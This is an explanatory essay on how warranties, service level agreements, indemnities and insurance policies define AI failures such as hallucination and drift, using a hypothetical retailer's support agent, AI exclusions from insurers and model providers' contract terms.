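# Defining AI failure in contracts: hallucination, drift and misalignment in insurance, warranties, service levels and indemnities

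## What a contract needs from a definition of failure

Businesses that use AI systems lose money when the systems fail, and they use contracts to settle who bears the loss. A company may hold its software supplier to a promise of quality, for instance, or buy insurance against its customers' claims. The parties have to agree in advance which events will count as a failure. Engineers call output a hallucination when it is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its source. Drift is a change over time that lowers a system's performance, and misalignment is behaviour that pursues something other than what the relevant people intended. Engineers can work with loose definitions of these terms, but a party that wants payment because of a hallucination has to prove to a judge or arbitrator that one occurred, against an opponent who stands to lose money.

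A hypothetical furniture retailer runs a customer support agent, a program that answers questions by chat and can carry out some actions itself. The agent answers 10,000 questions a month and can issue refunds of up to $200. The retailer is the deployer, the business that puts the system to use. It built the agent on a language model from another company, the model provider, which it pays $5,000 a month.

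### Four instruments

Four kinds of contract can move the cost of the agent's errors away from the retailer. The terms below are also invented, but each follows the usual structure for its kind of contract. The trigger is the event that must occur before payment or a remedy is due under a contract.

| Instrument | Who promises what | Trigger | What the retailer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The model provider promises that for 12 months the agent will perform as its documentation describes | The agent departs from the documentation | Repair or, if repair fails, the return of three months' fees ($15,000) |
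| Service level agreement (SLA) | The model provider promises that at least 99% of each month's answers will be correct | The measured score for a month is below 99% | A credit of 10% of that month's fee ($500) |
| Indemnity | The model provider promises to bear the cost of outsiders' claims over the agent's output | A customer or other outsider makes such a claim against the retailer | Legal costs, plus any settlement or damages |
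| Insurance policy | An insurer promises, for a premium, to pay for losses from the agent's errors | An error causes a loss in the policy period, and no exclusion removes it | The loss above a retention of $25,000, up to the policy limit |

An exclusion is a clause that removes a class of losses from a policy, and the retention is the part of each loss that the insured bears before the insurer pays.

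The sums in the last column bear little relation to one another or to the cost of an error. At exactly 99%, the agent gives 100 wrong answers a month. If each led to a $200 refund the customer was not owed, the retailer would lose $20,000 and the provider would owe it nothing under the SLA. At 98%, the loss could reach $40,000, against a credit of $500. The indemnity tracks the retailer's costs much more closely, but it pays only if someone outside the contract complains, and customers seldom complain about a refund they should not have had. Insurers call this kind of mismatch basis risk, meaning that a contract may pay without a loss or fail to pay for one.

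### Facts the parties can see and facts they can prove

Economists who study contracts separate facts the parties can observe from facts they can verify, meaning prove to a court or arbitrator at reasonable cost. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes an example the economist Oliver Hart gave about his own book. Anybody could read the book and judge its quality. But if Hart's royalties had depended on quality, neither he nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved that the book met a standard set beforehand. The royalties depended instead on sales, a consequence of quality that is easier to prove.

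Similarly, the retailer's managers can read a chat transcript and see that the agent's answer was evasive or likely to mislead. A warranty that the agent "will not mislead customers" describes what the retailer wants, but it makes a poor trigger because every dispute would require evidence of what a customer understood. If the provider instead promises that the agent will never give a return period other than the one on the retailer's returns page, the parties need only the chat log and a dated copy of the page to check whether the promise was broken.

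A narrow definition of failure can miss problems the parties did not foresee. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door but cannot easily specify purity in advance, since coal has many potential impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. "Accuracy" in an AI contract is similarly hard to specify in advance. A retailer whose contract covers errors about return periods may find a year later that its expensive errors concern delivery dates.

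Some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties do not expect the seller to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Drafters leave things out because they did not think of them, because thinking of them would take too much effort, or because no court could check them at reasonable expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems misstate objectives for largely similar reasons. If they are right, the retailer faces this difficulty both when it instructs the agent and when it writes a contract about the agent's failures.

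Scott and Triantis think that economists overstate the distinction between verifiable and unverifiable facts. Courts almost never observe a fact. They choose between evidence that each side has selected in its own interest, and in civil cases they ask only which account is more likely. The parties can also agree beforehand who must prove what. On this view, a fact is unverifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the clause's effect on behaviour is worth, so verifiability depends on the stakes. Paying an expert $10,000 to reconstruct why the agent gave an answer makes no sense for one $180 refund but is reasonable for a $2 million claim. This seems the better way to judge an AI clause, and it explains why a definition can work in a large policy but be useless in a small service contract.

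### Rules and standards

A promise that "at least 99% of answers will be correct" is a rule, while a promise that "the agent will answer with reasonable accuracy" is a standard. Scott and Triantis distinguish the two by who chooses the evidence that counts, and when. If a contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have chosen in advance to judge it by weight, and a court need only decide whether to believe the seller's weighing before delivery or the buyer's weighing the day after. If the contract calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must first decide whether and how much weight matters. A court asked about reasonable accuracy would likewise have to choose a benchmark, perhaps the scores of comparable agents or the error rate of the retailer's own staff.

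Rules cost more to write than standards but less to enforce. Every contract has to be written, but only those that end in a dispute incur enforcement costs, and settlement may avoid much of that expense. Scott and Triantis found the word "reasonable" in 53% of the 24,965 contracts in a database and "best efforts" in 17%, although economic theorists had predicted that parties would avoid vague terms. They suggest that parties use a precise term when evidence chosen in advance will stay a good guide whatever happens, and a vague one when the right evidence depends on later events.

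For the retailer that points to a mixture. The return period is a matter for a rule. How carefully the provider should test a new version of the model is harder to fix years ahead, and "reasonable care" may be the best that either side can do. The insurer Chubb expects arguments over standards of this sort: in its table of likely AI claims, Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* gives, as the point of dispute when drift causes customers' losses, whether monitoring was "reasonable". (Parties also leave terms vague on purpose, for reasons of strategy.)

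### Doubtful wording in an insurance policy

Many courts tend to read doubtful wording in an insurance policy in the policyholder's favour, because the insurer usually drafts the policy. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts the words forward". IRMI's insurance reference entry *Contra proferentem rule* describes three steps. The court first asks whether the wording is ambiguous. If it is, the court admits outside evidence of what the parties meant. Only if that evidence doesn't resolve the ambiguity does the court read the wording in favour of the insured.

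The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) shows how much money can depend on the meaning of one word. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached the drug company Merck through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and infected more than 40,000 of its machines. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its property policies, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack, and the insurers argued that "hostile" covers any act that shows ill will.

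About $699 million of cover was still in dispute by the time of the appeal. The court held that the exclusion required military action, and declined to give "hostile" its broadest possible meaning. Under New Jersey law the policyholder must show that a loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion removes it. Courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly. But a far-fetched reading does not create an ambiguity, and the judges cited several cases that insurers had won because the policy wording was plain. In one, an exclusion for improper handling of bodies applied to claims against the operators of a cemetery and crematory over body parts taken illegally from the dead.

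Suppose the retailer's insurer covers "hallucinations" without defining the word, and the agent repeats a false return period from an out-of-date document. The answer is a hallucination if the word means any false output, but not if it means only output that no source supports. A New Jersey court that found both readings fair would choose the one that favours cover. If the insurer had instead put the undefined word in an exclusion, the court would choose the narrow meaning and again find for the retailer.

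IRMI calls the rule "universally applied", which is too strong. In April 2026 the UK Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by policyholders over furlough payments and confirmed that courts interpret insurance policies as they do other contracts, by asking what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood. The English High Court was similarly restrained in *Makin v Protec Security Group* in 2025, which the law firm Deneys discusses in its note *Ambiguity in insurance policies*. The court's approach was that the rule does not apply where only one reading makes sense of the words. An insurer that leaves "hallucination" undefined therefore takes a larger risk in New Jersey than in London.

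### Three parts of a definition

A definition of failure that will hold up in a dispute has three parts. The first is a reference standard, which the parties compare an answer or action with to decide whether it was wrong. The second is a way of measuring the departure from that standard, including who checks, which answers they check and how much error is too much. The third is a link from the departure to a loss and to a party that must pay.

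Suppose a customer asks the agent whether she can still return a $180 lamp that arrived 45 days ago. The retailer's returns page allows 30 days, but the agent tells her she has 60 and issues the refund. Courts and tribunals already see cases like this. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises, a tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

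If the contract has no reference standard, the parties will argue about whether the answer was wrong. The retailer cites the returns page, while the provider cites a holiday email that promised customers 60 days and a staff manual that lets employees accept late returns from regular buyers. The agent's answer is false according to the page, true according to the email, and roughly what a generous employee might have done under the manual.

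A definition of failure needs to include how failure is measured. Otherwise, both sides can agree that an answer was wrong and still disagree about whether the agent failed. One bad answer in 10,000 is a score of 99.99% if the rest are right, but nobody has checked the other 9,999, and if the parties check only a sample, the result depends partly on chance. For example, they might check 200 randomly chosen answers a month and allow two errors. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 99% of the time will still miss the target in about one month in three, and an agent that is right 98% of the time will pass in about one month in four. The parties also have to decide whether a wrong return period counts the same as a wrong shop address.

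Without a link between the failure and the loss, everyone may accept that the answer was wrong and the monthly score too low, but still dispute who should pay and how much. The retailer had left an old returns page among the documents that the agent searches, and the provider had changed the model a week earlier, so each blames the other. The wording that connects cause to loss has itself produced a body of disputes. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the customer returned the lamp and the retailer resold it for $150, the loss may be $30, or nothing if a human employee would have made the same exception. Chubb lists proof of causation and of reliance among the likely points of dispute when a hallucinated instruction costs a customer money.

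Even with all three parts in place, the retailer may recover no money. Under the invented terms above, one bad refund does not bring the monthly score below 99%, leads to no claim from an outsider, and falls far below the insurance retention. The retailer can ask only for a repair under the warranty. If the agent gives 300 customers the same wrong answer in one month, the refunds total $54,000 and the score falls to 97%, assuming every other answer is right. The SLA credit is only $500. The insurer owes $29,000 if the refunds count as one loss under the policy, and nothing if they count as 300.

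### Silent AI and silent cyber

So far the retailer has had a policy that names the agent's errors. Many businesses have only older policies, which neither cover nor exclude AI by name. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use the term "silent-AI exposure" for a loss involving AI that falls under a non-AI policy that was not clearly written with AI in mind.

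The term copies "silent cyber", the insurance industry's name for cyber cover that may be implicit in ordinary property and liability policies. Covington's *The Noise About Silent Cyber Insurance Coverage* (2020), from the law firm that later argued Merck's appeal, traces it to the structure of "all risks" policies, which cover every risk to the insured property unless the insurer has specifically excluded it. Leung and colleagues date the concept to the aftermath of NotPetya. Merck's own policies are an imperfect example, because they expressly included the corruption of computer data. Their war exclusion, however, did not address cyberattacks, and the trial judge remarked that the insurers had done nothing to change its wording as such attacks became common.

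In the London insurance market, Lloyd's (2019) dealt with the problem by requiring underwriters either to affirm or to exclude cyber cover, starting with property damage policies that began on or after 1 January 2020. According to Lloyd's (2022), the last stage was complete in July 2021. But the 2019 bulletin defined cyber risk as any risk where the losses are "cyber-related", from malicious or accidental acts, which leaves "cyber" undefined.

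Losses involving AI are harder to match to an insurance policy than losses from a cyberattack. Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or just part of the background. Ropes & Gray note that cyber policies usually cover security incidents and data breaches, and the invented answer from the retailer's chatbot is neither. Policies for technology errors and omissions come closer, but they cover mistakes in supplying technology services or products, and this retailer sells furniture. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, adds that cover typically depends more on the legal character of the claim than on the technology. The same answer could therefore fall under different policies depending on how the customer's lawyer pleads the case.

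Both sides have reason to dislike this. An insurer with silent exposure carries a risk it has neither measured nor charged for, and it can expect to lose close cases in a court like New Jersey's. Ropes & Gray observe that a buyer may count on cover that the insurer later disputes, or assume it has none and never make a claim it was entitled to.

But explicit wording does not necessarily mean more cover. Leung and colleagues find that exclusions are resolving the ambiguity by removing cover, and Fenwick reports that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so an AI failure may be covered by none of them. Much of the new wording consists of exclusions, some of them on standard forms, and how much they exclude depends on which systems count as "artificial intelligence".

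## Which systems count as AI

Many of the new American exclusions take their definition from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that drafts standard forms for liability insurers. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation and some copyright claims) from a commercial general liability policy, the ordinary policy against claims by outsiders. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and finished work.

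All three forms share one definition. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. CG 35 08 uses the same words. Verisk based the definition on sources from government and the state insurance regulators' association, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the insurance agents' group Big “I”.

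An exclusion matters only for losses that the policy would otherwise cover. The retailer's mistaken refund on a lamp involves no injury or damage, so a general liability policy would not normally pay for it, with or without CG 40 47. If the agent told a customer that a tall bookcase did not need to be fixed to the wall, and the bookcase fell on her, the exclusion could determine whether the insurer pays.

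### Other insurers' wordings

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for its directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text of this "absolute" exclusion, which defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a decision, recommendation, prediction or piece of content. The definition includes generative systems "without limitation". The exclusion also lists promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which describes the lamp case almost exactly.

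Berkley's definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of 38 countries, agreed on in 2023 for use in laws and regulations. Gale's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (October 2025) compares Berkley's definition with other insurers' filings and notes that even a statistical model might qualify. If so, a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sofa sales from last year's could count as AI.

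Cincinnati Financial started from the same OECD text but added a phrase at each end. Its definition opens with "any technology that allows machines to mimic human thinking or learning" and closes with "in order to generate derived synthetic content". Berkley mentions synthetic content as one example among others, but Cincinnati's wording appears to make it the purpose that every system must serve, which would limit the definition to generative AI despite its very broad opening. Cincinnati could cite the opening words to argue for a broader reading, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably give more weight to the closing phrase.

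Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". This definition is circular, so it leaves a court with the ordinary meaning of the term, which changes as people get used to what machines can do. In a filing it later withdrew, Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool generates. Under that wording, the agent's false answer about the return period is generative AI but the agent itself is not, and the refund is hard to classify.

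Another approach is to name products. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* cites wording from Hamilton Insurance Group that gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Google has since renamed Bard. Outdated names do little harm when they only illustrate a general definition, but a definition made up of product names would soon be out of date.

### The definitions applied to five cases

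The table applies each definition to five systems that the retailer might use. The spell-checker is an old one that compares words with a fixed dictionary. The ranking model has learned from past sales which products to show first, and the résumé screener has learned from past hires how to score each applicant. In the last case, a shop employee asks a public chatbot on her own phone how much weight a shelf can hold and repeats the answer to a customer.

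| System | ISO | Berkley | Cincinnati | Frederick Mutual | Philadelphia (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | No: it has not learned from data | Disputed: it recommends a word but may not "infer" anything | Probably not: it creates no synthetic content | Unclear: the wording gives no test | Probably not: few people would call the tool AI |
| Product-ranking model | Disputed: a ranking may be a "response" | Yes: it makes recommendations | Probably not: it reorders existing listings | Probably: people commonly call such models AI | Probably not: a ranking is hardly content |
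| Résumé screener | Disputed: a score may be a "response" | Yes: it makes predictions | Probably not: a score is hardly synthetic content | Probably: people commonly call such tools AI | Probably not: a score is hardly content |
| Retailer's agent | Yes: it creates text | Yes: it creates content and makes decisions | Yes: it creates text | Yes: it is AI in the ordinary sense | Its answers, yes; its refunds, disputed |
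| Chatbot the employee consults | Yes: it creates text | Yes: it creates content | Yes: it creates text | Yes: it is AI in the ordinary sense | Yes, as to its answer |

The disputed entries for ISO depend on the meaning of "responses". Gale thinks that exclusions for generative AI would not necessarily apply to biased hiring software. Verisk's Joseph Lam, who helped write the forms, told Gale that they are limited to generative AI because several of Verisk's customers had said it tends to pose unique risks. But in ordinary English, a program that receives a résumé and returns a score has given a response. The narrower reading seems better, since almost every trained model responds to something and the word "generative" would add very little under the broader reading. The forms do not settle the question, so an insurer could still argue for the broader reading.

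A software update can also change the answer. Suppose the résumé screener's supplier replaces the scoring model with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant. The tool does the same job, and an applicant who suffers discrimination has much the same complaint, but the tool now plainly meets the ISO definition. The retailer may not even know that the supplier has made the change. (A discrimination claim would more likely fall under an employment practices policy, as Fenwick point out, so the wording that matters would be the exclusion in that policy.)

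In the employee's case, it is unclear whose use of AI counts. The ISO forms do not mention a user, while Berkley's exclusion applies to use "by any person or entity". The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a narrower exclusion from an actual policy, which covers only use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". Whether that includes an employee with a private account depends on how the policy defines the insured. Even under the broader wordings, the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, and the only record of the conversation may be on the employee's phone. Berkley's exclusion also covers an insured's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. If a supplier sends the retailer faulty assembly instructions written by a chatbot, Berkley could cite that clause even though the retailer used no AI.

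### Systems that answer and systems that act

The ISO definition depends on what a system can create. Critics object that this groups programs that only return text with agents that take actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that receive general instructions in ordinary language, form plans and take consequential actions with little or no human oversight. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an ordinary chatbot as an informational tool and an autonomous agent as more like a digital employee with broad access to a company's systems.

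Suppose the retailer has two versions of its support program to choose from. One writes replies and leaves refunds to staff, while the other also issues the refunds. Over a weekend, a fault makes both versions approve every request, and 400 customers each ask for $200. The version that issues refunds pays out $80,000 before staff return on Monday. If the retailer had used the other version, no money would have gone out, and staff could correct the 400 messages. The retailer might still have to honour some of them, as Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's discount, but it could try to limit the loss. Both versions are generative AI under the ISO forms, so the retailer gets no better cover for keeping a person in charge of payments.

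Some insurers now mention autonomous agents in their definitions, but they list them alongside language models and image generators, so the same exclusion applies to all three. This works for an insurer that wants to exclude all generative AI, but not for one that wants to cover chatbots and exclude agents, or to charge more for an agent that can issue refunds of up to $200 than for one that cannot issue refunds.

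### The case for breadth and the reply

Insurers have a serious reason to draft broadly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers have little loss history for pricing such an event. Trout and colleagues add that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one could affect many policyholders at once. Lam argues in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the business.

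However, Lyons' example fits Berkley's definition better than ISO's. A camera system that sorts good parts from bad creates no content in the usual sense, so it falls outside the ISO forms unless "pass" counts as a response. The fear of one error repeated thousands of times applies to automated decisions generally, and a definition limited to generative AI addresses only part of it.

Policyholders reply that AI is now involved in almost everything a business does. Policyholder Pulse lists marketing, customer service, logistics and financial forecasting, and argues that a broad exclusion could "swallow" the cover the customer paid for. Courts have often refused to read exclusions so broadly. Insurance brokers have similar worries. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,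 Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI merely develops an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss.

The strength of this reply depends on the business. A furniture retailer whose delivery driver drops a wardrobe on a customer's foot still has cover, unless the insurer can connect the accident to an AI tool, such as one that planned the route. How close a connection "arising out of" requires is a question of causation. Berkley's exclusion could leave a company that sells only AI-written reports with almost no errors and omissions cover, and the argument that the policy is illusory is strongest there. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal that no leading case has yet tested either side's position.

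Presenters from Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, expect some insurers to adopt blanket AI exclusions and others to exclude AI but restore cover for uses that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check. To restore cover, the retailer might have to list its support agent in its insurance application and keep the agent's logs. The employee's private chatbot would remain excluded.

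### How far the exclusions have spread

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, reviewed insurers' state filings and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (about 58%) were already in force. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. The records include umbrella policies and errors and omissions cover as well as general liability, so the retailer could find a generative AI exclusion in a policy that might otherwise have paid for the agent's wrong answers.

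Regulators have seldom objected to these filings. According to Insuraviews figures reported by Big “I”, they had approved just over 41% and disapproved less than 1% by 21 April 2026. The rest presumably had no final decision, though in some states an insurer can use a form without waiting for one. When regulators did reject an AI exclusion, their reasons included overly broad language and a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

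None of these numbers measures how many policies contain an exclusion. Insurers often file a form to keep it available, then add it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. In 2025 George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo was about to launch insurance for generative AI, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. Lam said in July 2026 that he did not know how many were adopting them. The broker Gallagher reports that they have begun to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. A partner at the law firm Clyde & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of their use.

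Outside the ISO forms, insurers have little agreed language for defining AI. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), collected definitions from the EU's AI Act, guidance for judges and two LMA studies. One study describes AI as automated software that generates information from a statistical model, which would include the ranking model. The other describes generative AI as a deep learning algorithm that produces content in response to users. Hopkins used Berkley's wording as a specimen policy definition.

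In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still recommending that the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) and ISO issue model definitions, exclusions and triggers for AI. None of the clauses that the LMA (2026) announced between late June and mid-September concerned AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are expressly writing AI cover into their policies. Under a clause that grants cover, unlike an exclusion, the customer wants "AI" defined as broadly as possible and the insurer has reason to define it narrowly.

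## Failure as breach of a promised specification

In a warranty claim, the buyer has to show that the seller promised something about the product and that the product fell short, whether or not the product counts as AI. Sales law has used this idea of failure for centuries. A merchant who sells vinegar as wine has broken a promise, whatever made the wine spoil. A claim over an AI service therefore depends on what the seller promised, and the large model providers promise very little about the quality of their models' output.

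### What the model providers promise

The table compares the standard business terms of three providers. A large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

| Provider | Promise about performance | Position on output | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" | No guarantee of accuracy; the customer must evaluate it | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
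| Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026) | None in these terms | Factual statements may be false, incomplete or misleading | 12 months' fees, except under indemnities |
| Google Cloud (July 2026) | Uptime, and speed for some models, under a separate SLA | May be inaccurate or offensive | For previews of new features, at most $25,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply their services "as is", so the customer accepts them with their faults. Both also exclude implied warranties, which are unwritten promises that American law adds to many sales. The best known is merchantability, which requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. A court would struggle to apply it to a language model, since people use the same model to write poems, check code and answer questions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has recorded a newer OpenAI agreement, dated 1 January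 2026, that still limits liability to 12 months' fees.

Some of these terms fit a customer support agent badly. Anthropic requires its customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the retailer's agent ran on one of Anthropic's models, the retailer would have to tell shoppers to check what the agent told them about returns, even though answering those questions is the agent's job. Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an AI agent's actions, for deciding which systems it is allowed to access, and for supervising it. Under that clause, the retailer is responsible for the $180 refund on the lamp, even if a fault in the model led the agent to approve it.

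For the retailer, 12 months' fees come to $60,000, which would cover the 300 mistaken refunds. But the retailer would have to prove a breach and show that the refunds were a direct loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude "consequential" losses. Anthropic's terms also treat neither party as the drafter, so a customer could not easily invoke the rule that courts read ambiguous wording against whoever wrote it.

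Companies that build products on these models often pass the disclaimers on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat Anthropic's warning about factual statements almost word for word and bind the customer to Anthropic's latest terms. A retailer that bought a finished agent from such a company would have no better promise of accuracy than a retailer that built its own agent.

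### Conformity to the documentation

Software sellers commonly promise that a product will "perform substantially in accordance with the documentation". This promise works well for ordinary software. Suppose the manual for the retailer's accounting program says the program adds 8% sales tax to every invoice, but the invoice for a $100 chair comes to $106. Anyone can measure the error by entering the sale again, getting the same total and comparing it with the manual, which serves as the reference standard.

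Google Cloud gives a warranty of this type for its Premium Software, which customers run on systems they manage. Google promises that the software will materially conform to its documentation for one year after delivery. If the customer reports a fault within 30 days of discovering it, Google will repair or replace the software, or refund what the customer prepaid if neither is commercially reasonable. The invented warranty in the retailer example has much the same structure.

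Part of a language model's documentation can support a warranty in the same way. Suppose it states that the model will always write a refund request as an order number followed by an amount. If a request has no order number, that is a breach, and the buyer can prove it from the log. But a correctly formatted request that refunds $180 to the wrong customer is not a breach, because the documentation specifies only the format.

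The warranty is much harder to apply to false answers. If the documentation warns that the model sometimes makes mistakes, a false answer is consistent with it. The retailer could probably still argue successfully that this warning does not cover an agent that gets every answer wrong. But if the warning gives no error rate, an arbitrator has no threshold for deciding where, between 1% and 100% wrong answers, a breach begins. The provider could plausibly maintain that an agent that is wrong 20% of the time conforms to the documentation, even though it would ruin the retailer's customer service.

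Repeating the question may not help either, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the agent may give the right return period on the second attempt. Repeating one sale is enough to test the accounting program, but to test the agent the retailer needs a sample of answers and an agreed error rate, and the documentation supplies neither.

A customer's best reply may lie in the definition of "Documentation". OpenAI's covers documentation that it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". The retailer could argue that this includes published test results, and since the "as is" clause is subject to the warranty, a statement in the documentation would prevail over the disclaimer. If OpenAI had reported that a model answered 95% of factual questions correctly, an agent that managed only 80% would then look like a breach. OpenAI could respond that a test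 score records how a model did on particular questions and promises nothing about the retailer's returns policy. That response seems right for most published scores. (Providers also publish documents about how their models should behave, which raise a similar question about misalignment.)

The provider can also change the standard. Google Cloud defines its documentation as the version it makes generally available, "as may be updated from time to time". A customer that wants to rely on a particular statement should keep a dated copy, preferably attached to the contract. OpenAI agrees to notify customers if an update materially reduces its services' functionality, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave. The agreement does not state whether functionality includes accuracy. A retailer that scores 200 answers once a month might not notice a decline in accuracy until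 the five days have passed.

Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests of its services but does not let them authorize a third party to do so. It is debatable whether checking the answers of one's own agent counts as a benchmark test. If it does, the retailer could not hire an independent tester, whose evidence an arbitrator would probably trust more than the retailer's own.

### What "available" means

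The retailer's invented SLA promises that 99% of answers will be correct. Published SLAs for AI services usually promise availability instead, which is far easier to measure. Google Cloud's *AI Commerce Search on Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience Service Level Agreement*, which covers a product that helps shoppers search an online store, promises 99.9% uptime. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the retailer's agent had the same uptime and its questions came in evenly, about 10 of the 10,000 would go unanswered.

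Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, shows how such a promise works for a language model. Google promises 99.5% uptime for most models and calculates it as follows:

1. Count the valid requests that end in a server error, which the web's standard codes mark with a number in the 500s.
2. Treat the service as down while these errors exceed 5% of valid requests.
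3. Ignore any period of downtime shorter than five consecutive minutes.
4. Subtract the remaining downtime from the minutes in the month, and divide by the minutes in the month.

A server normally returns a false answer with the HTTP status code 200, which means the request succeeded. A model that answered every question wrongly for a month, but without a server error, would therefore have 100% uptime.

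The thresholds also exclude some real interruptions. If 4% of requests failed all month, 400 of the retailer's questions would get an error, but the service would never count as down. The retailer's software could resend most of those questions, which may be why Google tolerates a few errors. In an extreme case, the service could fail for four minutes, recover for one, and repeat this all month, leaving it unusable 80% of the time with a reported uptime of 100%.

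The definition is also circular, even though it consists almost entirely of numbers. Google measures the error rate over a "Downtime Period", but nobody can identify a Downtime Period without knowing the error rate. This is a small drafting flaw, since in practice both sides can presumably look at the errors minute by minute.

If the service misses its target, Google gives a credit. The last column assumes the retailer's whole $5,000 monthly bill is for the covered service.

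| Monthly uptime | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit | Value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | Up to 3 hours 36 minutes | None | $0 |
| 99.0% to below 99.5% | Up to 7 hours 12 minutes | 10% | $500 |
| 95.0% to below 99.0% | Up to 36 hours | 25% | $1,250 |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 50% | $2,500 |

At exactly 99% uptime, about 100 of the retailer's customers would find the agent unavailable, and the retailer could claim $500. Most of those customers could try again later or call. If the agent were always available but gave 100 customers a false answer, the retailer could claim no credit.

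To get the credit, the customer must ask for it within 30 days and supply log files that show when the outages occurred. Google applies the credit to future bills and caps it at half the month's charge. The credit is the customer's only remedy for a missed target. The SLA does not cover previews, faults in the customer's own software, quotas, or causes outside Google's reasonable control. It also excludes requests that use Grounding with Google Search, a feature that bases the model's answers on search results. A retailer that switched the feature on to get better-supported answers would lose the uptime promise for those requests.

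Google Cloud makes a separate promise about speed to customers who reserve capacity. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median speed should be at least 60 tokens (words or parts of words) per second in 99% of the month's five-minute intervals, whether or not the answers are true. Measurement starts when the first token of the visible answer arrives, so the wait before it does not count.

Even availability promises can change within weeks. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* set an availability target of 99.5% for every model in its version of 19 May 2026. By 30 June, Google had lowered the target to 95% for certain models listed in its documentation. For those models, permitted downtime rose from 3 hours 36 minutes to 36 hours a month, and the customer gets no credit until downtime exceeds that limit.

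### The vendors' case

Model providers have good reasons to promise availability and refuse to promise accuracy. They sell the same model for many uses, and what counts as an error depends on the use. Inventing a return period is a serious fault in customer support, but a novelist may want the model to invent a shop with exactly that policy. The provider has no single standard of accuracy to apply to both.

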